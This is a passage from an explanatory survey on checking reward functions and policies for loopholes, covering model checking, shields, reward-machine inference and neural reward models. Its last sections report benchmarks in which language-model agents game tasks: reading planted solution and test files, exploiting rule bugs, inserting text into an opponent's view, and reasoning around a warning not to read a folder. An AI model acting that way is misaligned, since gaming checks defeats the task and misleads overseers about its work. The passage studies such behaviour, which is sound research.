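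Refinement removes such false alarms. The program traces the reported run in the original model, finds the step that is impossible there, and splits the merged state responsible. Here it could split "low" into levels 1–2 and levels 3–5. The battery then cannot reach 0 before the second step, when the robot is already at the dock, so the check succeeds. The merged model allows everything the robot can do in the original model, so the result also holds for the original.

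When an abstraction removes behaviour, any loophole found in it is real, but finding none doesn't rule out loopholes in the behaviour it leaves out. Checking only one fixed policy is an extreme case.

Gross and colleagues also use abstraction to get bounds for a trained policy. They can treat fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 as one level, at which the taxi may take any action its network would choose at any of the three. Storm then computes the smallest and largest probabilities of running out of fuel, and the trained policy's true probability lies between them. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) builds an abstraction of a neural controller running in its environment and refines it in stages. The abstraction gives bounds on the probability of safe operation from different starting conditions, but only over a limited number of steps, so the bounds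 don't cover later failures such as the cleaning robot's spills.

An abstraction made for safety may leave out details that a loophole search needs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool for shields, which are programs that block dangerous actions during training or use. To compute a shield, the designer keeps only the features that matter for the constraint, and can replace random events with an opponent's choices so that the result holds in the worst case.

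Suppose only 5 of the 20 lamps affect whether the constraint on the lamp grid is met. Dropping the other 15 leaves 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 states. But if the reward depends on those 15 lamps, a model checker cannot use the smaller model to determine whether a policy that breaks the constraint earns any reward. It can then rule out a loophole only by proving that no policy breaks the constraint, which is rarely true.

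A shield avoids this problem by restricting the agent's actions, whatever the reward is. Pranger and Könighofer's example blocks any action with more than a 5 percent chance of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that takes a 5 percent risk at each of 15 steps never exceeds it, yet has a 54 percent chance of reaching an unsafe state. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

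### Sampling and partial exploration

Sampling needs little memory because the program only has to store the current run. If 18,400 runs of one policy, the number from the first section, contain no violation, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the policy's probability of a violation in a run of that length is below about 1 in 6,000. If the true probability is one in a million, there is a 98 percent chance that 18,400 runs will contain no violation.

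Some tools explore only part of the model but can still bound the probability of a violation. They get an upper bound by assuming that every unexplored state leads to a violation, and a lower bound by assuming that none do. If the upper bound over all policies is below the permitted limit, this proves that no policy in the model exceeds that limit, even if most states remain unexplored.

How well partial exploration works depends on the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Storm with PET, a partial-exploration tool, on long-run average rewards. PET needed only a very small part of one model with 119,305 states, but both tools took about 42 seconds. On a consensus protocol model with 104,576 states, Storm took 5 seconds and PET took an hour and a quarter.

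If the program has to estimate the transition probabilities from a simulator, the bounds hold only with a chosen level of confidence. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) compares a method that builds such a partial model with one that learns the values directly, on nine standard models with up to 36 hours per run. The direct method did considerably better. Measuring the errors required the correct value for each model, so the experiment could only include models small enough to solve in another way. A designer who needs sampling because the model is too large has no correct value to compare with.

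### A proof covers only the model

Even an exact check of all policies can miss a danger that the model leaves out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a package-delivery robot that has learned its model of a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered also use the shortcut.

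Suppose a forklift hits the robot on one trip in 50. The model contains no forklifts, so the checker correctly computes that the maximum probability of a collision in the shortcut, over all policies, is 0. In the actual warehouse, the robot has an 87 percent chance of a collision within 100 trips. A different query or a more precise solver would not help, because the checker computes the value of each state from the next states listed in the model. The search for the best return makes the error more dangerous because it favours the shortcut, which is fast and apparently safe.

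In a research agenda that has not been developed into a tested tool, Delgrange proposes that a verifier should mark rarely visited routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data there. Delgrange also suggests that language models could write models of new environments in PRISM's language and correct them using a model checker's feedback. The checker could confirm that such a model satisfies a specification, but confirming that it describes the warehouse would require observing the warehouse itself.

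Wrong probabilities can hide a loophole even if the model contains every relevant event. In the patrolling robot's office, attempting the repair is optimal at a discount factor of 0.99 if the chance of damage is below 0.37. Suppose the designer estimates this chance at 0.4, but it is really 0.2. The checker finds that the optimal policy takes the long way, but a robot trained in the real office learns to attempt the repair. Repeating the check for values between 0.1 and 0.5 would have revealed the problem. Volk and colleagues describe a more systematic option in Storm, which lets the designer enter a range for each probability instead of a single number. Ranges don't help when the model leaves out something relevant, such as a forklift.

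### Labels, simulators and missing actions

Labels can be wrong even if the model describes every movement correctly. Suppose the label "collision" holds exactly when a robot and a worker are in the same cell. If they stand in neighbouring cells and swap places in one step, they would collide in a real aisle, but in the model they are never in the same cell, so the swap does not violate G ¬collision.

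Labels and states also have to match what the agent observes. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's tool write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If the model is coarse, this function has to round continuous measurements. A mistake in the function makes the shield look up the wrong state and allow actions that are safe only in that state.

Agents often train in a simulator that is separate from the model being checked. Gross and colleagues let users supply both and assume no formal relation between them. Suppose the simulator has a bug that lets a robot pass through a wall by pushing against a corner, and the robot can learn to use this as a shortcut. In the checked model, pushing against the corner does nothing, so the robot appears to stand still when the trained policy is checked, and a search over all policies never finds the shortcut.

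A designer can sometimes detect such a difference from the return. If the agent's average return in the simulator exceeds the maximum possible in the model by more than sampling error, the simulator and the model must differ. A return below that maximum doesn't show that they agree.

Generating the model from the simulator, or the simulator from the model, avoids many of these mismatches. Gross and colleagues' tool can use the PRISM model itself as the training environment, and Pranger and Könighofer generate PRISM models automatically from a set of grid worlds. The simulator may still differ from the environment where the agent is deployed. Gross and Spieker's Freeway, for instance, is a simplified version of the video game with fewer pixels and the chicken fixed in the middle column, so the 70 percent chance of crossing the road applies only to that version.

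Finally, "all policies" means all policies that use the model's actions. In the game Orchard, when the die shows the raven, the model has only one action, which moves the raven one step forward. A child who moves it back instead could win more often than Storm's maximum. Leaving that move out is right for the board game, because the question was how well a player can do within the rules. But an agent's designer may have listed only the actions it is supposed to take, and the proof then doesn't cover any others, although nobody has shown that they are impossible.

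While the agent is running, a program can compare each observed transition with the model. A single transition with probability 0 in the model shows that the model is wrong, so the proof no longer applies. This check would detect the child, because the raven's position is part of the state. It would not detect a forklift that passes close to the robot without touching it, because nothing the model records would change.

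## Learned rewards: from demonstrations to neural reward models

In most of the cases so far, a person or a program had written the reward in a form that a checker could read. Many designers instead fit a reward to data, because they find good behaviour easier to demonstrate or recognise than to describe. A learned reward can be wrong wherever the data contain no examples. A model checker can handle a learned table of rewards over a finite model like any other reward, but it can verify little about a neural network that scores text.

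### Demonstrations without failures

In apprenticeship learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and an algorithm looks for a reward that accounts for the demonstrations and a policy that does well under it. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, added a probabilistic model checker to Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm. In that algorithm, the reward for a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to a goal, with weights to be learned. For each policy, the algorithm computes the expected discounted total of every feature. It picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats this until some policy's totals are within a chosen distance of the expert's.

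Zhou and Li showed how this can fail on an 8 by 8 grid with a goal in one corner and some unsafe cells. At each step, the agent has a 20 percent chance of moving at random. The optimal policy for the true reward enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6 percent. They gave the algorithm 10,000 demonstrations of this policy, none of which entered an unsafe cell. These must have been selected, since about a quarter of the policy's runs enter one. The learned reward was high at the goal but nearly the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours. The resulting policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6 percent. Real demonstrations often leave out unsafe behaviour too, because demonstrating a crash, for example, would wreck the vehicle.

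The tolerance may be part of the problem. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the discount factor is 0.99 and the expert walks round the unsafe cells, collecting a total of 85 for the feature "at the goal" and 0 for "in an unsafe cell". A shorter route through three unsafe cells has totals of 87 and 3. The distance between the two pairs of totals is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Zhou and Li's experiments used a tolerance of 10, so the algorithm would accept the shorter route as a good imitation.

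### Using counterexamples to correct the reward

Zhou and Li address this by writing the safety requirement as a formula, such as "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20 percent". Their algorithm starts from any policy that satisfies the formula, such as staying in the starting cell. In each round, the learner chooses weights and computes the best policy for them, and PRISM checks whether that policy satisfies the formula. If it does, the algorithm adds it to a set of safe candidates. If not, another program returns a counterexample, here a set of paths into unsafe cells whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

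The learner then chooses new weights to maximise k times the margin by which the expert beats the safe candidates, plus (1 − k) times the margin by which the safe candidates beat the counterexamples. At k = 1 this is ordinary apprenticeship learning. The learner lowers k after each unsafe policy. After a safe one, it resets k to 1 and looks for a safe policy closer to the expert's.

In our example, the agent that stays in the starting cell has totals of 0 and 0. The paths in the counterexample end at the first unsafe cell, so their totals are about 0 and 1. The weights are then proportional to 85k for the goal and −(1 − k) for unsafe cells. Halving k each time gives the learner the following rewards.

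| k | Weight of the goal | Weight of unsafe cells | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | through the unsafe cells |
| 1/8 | 1.00 | −0.08 | through the unsafe cells |
| 1/32 | 0.94 | −0.34 | through the unsafe cells |
| 1/64 | 0.80 | −0.60 | round them |

After six halvings, the best policy has the same totals as the expert, and the algorithm stops. Zhou and Li proved that, given a safe starting policy, the algorithm always returns a policy that satisfies the formula and is at least as close to the expert's as the starting one. In the worst case, it returns the starting policy, under which the agent never leaves its cell.

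On their grid, the returned policy entered unsafe cells with probability 19.0 percent when the limit was 20 percent, and 4.2 percent when the limit was 5 percent. They also tested the algorithm on cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The cart breaks the safety rule if it is far from the centre while the pole leans at least 20 degrees towards the same side.

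| Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall without moving the cart far. The policy found under the 10 percent limit also satisfies the 30 percent limit, and it is safer and performs better than the policy found under that looser limit. So the loop finds safe policies but not the best trade-off between safety and performance. In another test, a car had to climb a hill within 66 steps while obeying speed limits near the edges. Ordinary apprenticeship learning broke the speed limits with probability 69.2 percent and took 54 steps on average. When that probability was limited to 30 percent, it fell to 18.9 percent and the average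 rose to 64 steps. Under a 20 percent limit, the car never reached the top.

Zhou and Li treated the true dynamics as unknown, so they computed the probabilities for the cart and the car on finite models built from sampled data. The average step counts come from the simulators. Zhou and Li did not report how often the policies broke the rules in the simulators, so the guarantee covers only the sampled models. The method is also slow on larger models. The parts of one round took a total of about 1.4 seconds on a 64-cell grid and about 57 seconds on a 4,096-cell grid.

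PRISM checked one policy per round, so the guarantee does not extend to the learned reward. With the final weights in our example, the route through the unsafe cells earns only about 0.3 percent less than the safe route. If a designer reused this reward to train a new agent, a nearly optimal policy could cross the unsafe cells every time. The designer can detect this before training because the model is finite and the weights are known. All the queries from the cleaning robot's room apply unchanged.

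### Reward machines inferred from traces

A table of rewards per state cannot represent a task with stages, so other methods infer a whole reward machine from traces, which are sequences of labels with the rewards received. An early method by Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) focused on which label sequences can occur and, as Corazza and colleagues note, ignored the reward values.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) infers the machine while the agent trains. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and uses it to guide learning. Whenever the real rewards in an episode differ from those the machine predicts, the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored traces. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly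 when some machine with k states fits, and it stops when a solver finds a solution. Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits is NP-complete, so larger problems often require faster heuristics.

Xu and colleagues proved that the learned reward machine and policy almost surely converge to the correct ones if the episodes are long enough and the algorithm always finds a smallest machine. In one experiment, a car had to reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. Their agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two standard methods still earned almost no reward after up to two million steps.

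A model checker can analyse an inferred machine just like a hand-written one, but the inferred machine is guaranteed to match the true reward only on the traces the algorithm has seen. For example, the coffee robot's true reward might be 1 for each of the first three cups and 0 afterwards, because only three people work in the office. A machine for this reward needs seven states. The original two-state machine, which gives a reward of 1 for every cup, produces the same rewards until the fourth delivery. The table assumes the three-cell corridor with the robot starting in the hall.

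| Cups delivered | Fewest steps needed | Total reward, true machine | Total reward, two-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 39 | 3 | 10 |

If training episodes last 14 steps, the two-state machine fits every trace the robot can produce, so an algorithm that looks for the smallest machine will choose it over the true one. At a discount factor of 0.99, a checker computes a best return of 22.4 for the inferred machine, while the best return under the true machine is about 2.8. If the designer has also written the constraint "never deliver a fourth cup", the checker will report that the inferred machine rewards breaking it. If the limit existed only in the original reward, the inference has lost it, and the checker has nothing to compare the machine with.

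The learned machine can also lack a fault that the original reward program has. Suppose the original program has the fault from the first section and keeps rewarding a robot that pushes against the office wall. If every episode ends at the first delivery, the sound machine and the faulty machine both fit the traces, and both have two states. The algorithm may return the sound one, which then passes every check, while an agent trained on the original program still finds the loophole.

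In Xu and colleagues' method, the agent keeps receiving the original rewards, so in longer episodes the fourth cup would produce a counterexample and correct the machine. A designer who replaces the original reward with the inferred machine loses this source of correction. Xu and colleagues also point out that several machines can encode the same reward in a given environment, because they differ only on label sequences that cannot occur there. Those differences may matter if someone uses the machine in another building, where such sequences might occur.

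When rewards are noisy, more reward machines fit the same observations. Corazza and colleagues describe a machine that gives a reward between 0 and 1 for one label and between 10 and 100 for another. If the algorithm knows only that each reward lies within 45 of its average, it can assign the first label any average from −44 to 45 and still fit every observation. An inferred machine could therefore penalise behaviour that should be rewarded. Their method corrects each estimate by taking the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed, which converges to the right average only in the limit. Xu and colleagues' method timed out on noisy rewards because it kept inferring larger machines. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) extends that method to labels that the agent cannot observe with certainty.

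### How many traces would be enough

If the designer knows an upper limit on the size of the true machine, traces of some finite length are enough. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) proved this in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* for a learner that sees an agent's states and its probability of taking each action, but no rewards or labels. With |S| environment states and at most u machine states, trajectories of length up to |S|u² rule out every candidate machine that longer ones could.

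The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. Each step has an environment state, a true machine state and a candidate state, so there are at most |S|u² combinations. A longer trajectory must repeat a combination, and cutting out the part between the repeats doesn't change where it ends. The same argument applies to observed rewards. If our two-state and seven-state machines differ on any run in the corridor, they must differ on a run of at most 3 × 2 × 7 = 42 steps. But a learner would need to see every run up to that length, and the number of runs grows exponentially with length.

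A designer who relies on a random sample of traces can make a wrong machine unlikely but not impossible. *HEXIS* (2026), which converts agents' skills into state machines instead of learning rewards, gives a bound that also applies here. Suppose there are N candidate machines, and each new trace rules out any given wrong one with probability at least q. The probability that some wrong machine still fits all n traces is then at most (N − 1)(1 − q)ⁿ. For 1,000 candidates, 110 traces bring this below 1 percent if q is 0.1, but about 11,500 are needed if q is 0.001. In the corridor with 14-step episodes, no trace can rule out the two-state machine, so q is 0 and the bound never falls below 1.

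Training tends to make q small for the behaviour a loophole search needs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that an agent may collect successful traces along only one path and miss the dead ends and alternative routes. Its method adds examples generated from the previous machine. These examples can preserve what the algorithm has learned, but they can't reveal behaviour that no trace has shown.

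### Why neural reward models are harder to check

To train a language model on human preferences, a developer usually shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. A neural network then learns to give each answer a score r, so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A score difference of 2, for example, means a predicted 88 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The comparisons constrain scores only for answers like those people saw, but reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring answer, whether or not it resembles those.

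The main obstacle to model checking a neural reward is the number of possible inputs, not the network itself. If the reward scores moves in the coffee robot's corridor, a program can run the network on every possible move and store the results in a table for PRISM to use. A table for text would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no obvious way of merging them into a manageable number of states.

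The other ingredients are missing too. An automaton needs labels such as "at the office", but a program cannot reliably decide whether an answer is honest or whether it contains a subtle mistake. A second neural network could supply such labels, but any proof would then depend on that network being right. If the language model acts as an agent, the designer also needs a model of its environment, including how users, websites and other programs will respond. Finally, somebody has to state the constraint. A program verifier can provide the reward when the task is to write code for a formal specification, but most requests have no such specification.

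Researchers have methods for verifying neural networks on whole regions of inputs. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) describes the basic procedure and applies it to a policy. The user specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output. The verifier propagates the ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain a set that contains every possible output, then checks whether the whole set satisfies the condition.

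We can try this on a very small reward network, r(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), where x is a robot's progress between 0 and 1. The reward is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the verifier computes only that r lies between −0.5 and 1. The possible negative reward is a false alarm caused by abstraction. If the verifier splits the range of x at 0.5, the bounds on r are 0 to 0.5 for the lower half and 0 to 1 for the upper half, which proves that the reward is never negative.

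Such a proof could show that a reward network never gives a positive score to a collision in a specified range of positions and speeds. Like the checks of the racing car's reward, it covers single inputs, not the reward a policy can collect over time.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that reward models learned in a certain way satisfy axioms of rational choice under stated conditions. One axiom is transitivity, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. This kind of coherence doesn't rule out loopholes, because any reward that gives each outcome a single number, including the score that made the boat circle in the lagoon, ranks outcomes transitively.

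In 2020, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* called for techniques to verify that learned rewards reflect what users want. It examined which inputs affected a reward network's output and how changes to the input altered it, and found that some networks relied on surprising information. But these methods poorly predicted whether a reward would still work in a new environment, partly because an agent could do well there even if the reward's output had changed. There still seems to be no published formal check of a reward model that scores a language model's answers.

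A designer could try to distil a neural reward by fitting a small, readable model, such as a decision tree or an automaton, to its scores. A checker could then analyse the copy, but a proof about the copy would not cover the network, because the two are known to agree only on the inputs somebody compared. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) aims to learn an automaton directly from preferences. Answering an equivalence query means judging whether a proposed automaton is right for every input, which a person can rarely do for a complicated task.

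### Searching for behaviour that a reward model overrates

When researchers have no proof that a reward model is correct, they test it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human ratings to temporal logic. It finds that methods whose judgments are easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task. To assess a judging method itself, researchers measure how well it agrees with human labels or how well a policy trained on it performs. They can also measure its errors when someone searches for inputs that it scores wrongly, which is the closest of the three to looking for loopholes.

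*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an early method of this kind. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from random behaviour. It then constructs imaginary trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Some trajectories maximise predicted reward, so a bad one among them is a false positive that an agent could exploit. Others minimise predicted reward, maximise disagreement between several copies of the reward network, or differ as much as possible from earlier trajectories. The networks train on the new labels, and the process repeats.

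Maximising the predicted reward corresponds to using a model checker to find the best return. The user's judgment replaces the written constraint, so unlike a formal search, the method can expose a violation nobody thought to forbid.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a task in which an agent must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The agent starts far from the trap in training and near it in the test. Two comparison methods used labels only on trajectories from the training environment, which rarely came near the trap. Their reward networks wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal towards the trap was good. The resulting agents never completed the test task and had a failure rate of 75 percent. ReQueST's network classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

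The experiment's setup favoured ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the test environment different from the training environment. The users were simulated and always had access to the true reward. The false-positive rate fell close to zero on a fixed set of expert and random trajectories, but an optimiser might still find errors outside that set.

The search itself can also miss loopholes. It improves a trajectory by small steps, so it may stop at one that scores well and miss a very different one that scores higher. A setting also controls how far trajectories may depart from those that are likely under a learned model of the environment. In a car-racing game with similar conditions in training and testing, ReQueST worked best when the search was restricted to trajectories that were possible under the model. With that restriction, the search would miss any exploit that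 the model wrongly excludes. A false positive found by ReQueST therefore proves that the reward is wrong, provided that the user labelled it correctly, but the reward may still have loopholes if the search finds none.

### Planted loopholes

Another kind of test measures how often an agent uses a loophole that the experimenters already know about. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) wraps an existing task in a program that adds exploits and automatically records whether the agent uses them. The reward is the task's ordinary score, not a neural reward model. Earlier tests often relied on people or language models to read transcripts and decide whether an agent had cheated.

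They applied this to TextArena, a collection of text-based games, by giving agents access to a simulated file system. In some single-player games, a file contained the solution or the rules had a bug. The faulty Tower of Hanoi, for instance, let the agent place a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The table gives the share of three-game series in which a model used the exploit at least once, averaged over 12 language models.

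| Exploit | Average rate | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Using a bug in the rules | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Reading the solution | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In most cases, models used exploits more often as the games became harder. Forbidding exploits made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. In a longer test of ten consecutive games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate exploitation, but acknowledge that a model may also open a file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident.

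Three months later, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the design to 89 programming and system-administration tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and recorded every access to those files. Five models attempted each task once without a warning and once with each of four warnings. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

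| Model | No warning | Avoid vulnerabilities | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

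Roth and colleagues consider the general warning about vulnerabilities the most realistic, because a designer usually can't name a loophole that nobody has found. Even with that warning, four of the models opened the files in 12 to 25 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often than it did without the warning.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the printed text only explains what the files are for. In one unwarned run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor correctly recorded an access, but it is debatable whether this was cheating. A run by GLM-5.2 more closely resembles the cases where an agent meets a specification without doing the task. The model was told not to read the folder's contents,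 and it reasoned that running the scripts there might still be allowed.

These tests have an exact label, taken from recorded file accesses, and a written constraint, both of which preference-trained reward models usually lack. But they only sample the behaviour of particular models. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files in 88 runs when told not to read the folder, but if we treat those runs as a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The monitor also records no exploit if an agent passes the tests by another trick without opening the folder, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

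A low rate for one loophole also doesn't predict the rate for another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by exploiting the tests, they did so in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, they exploited at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench.
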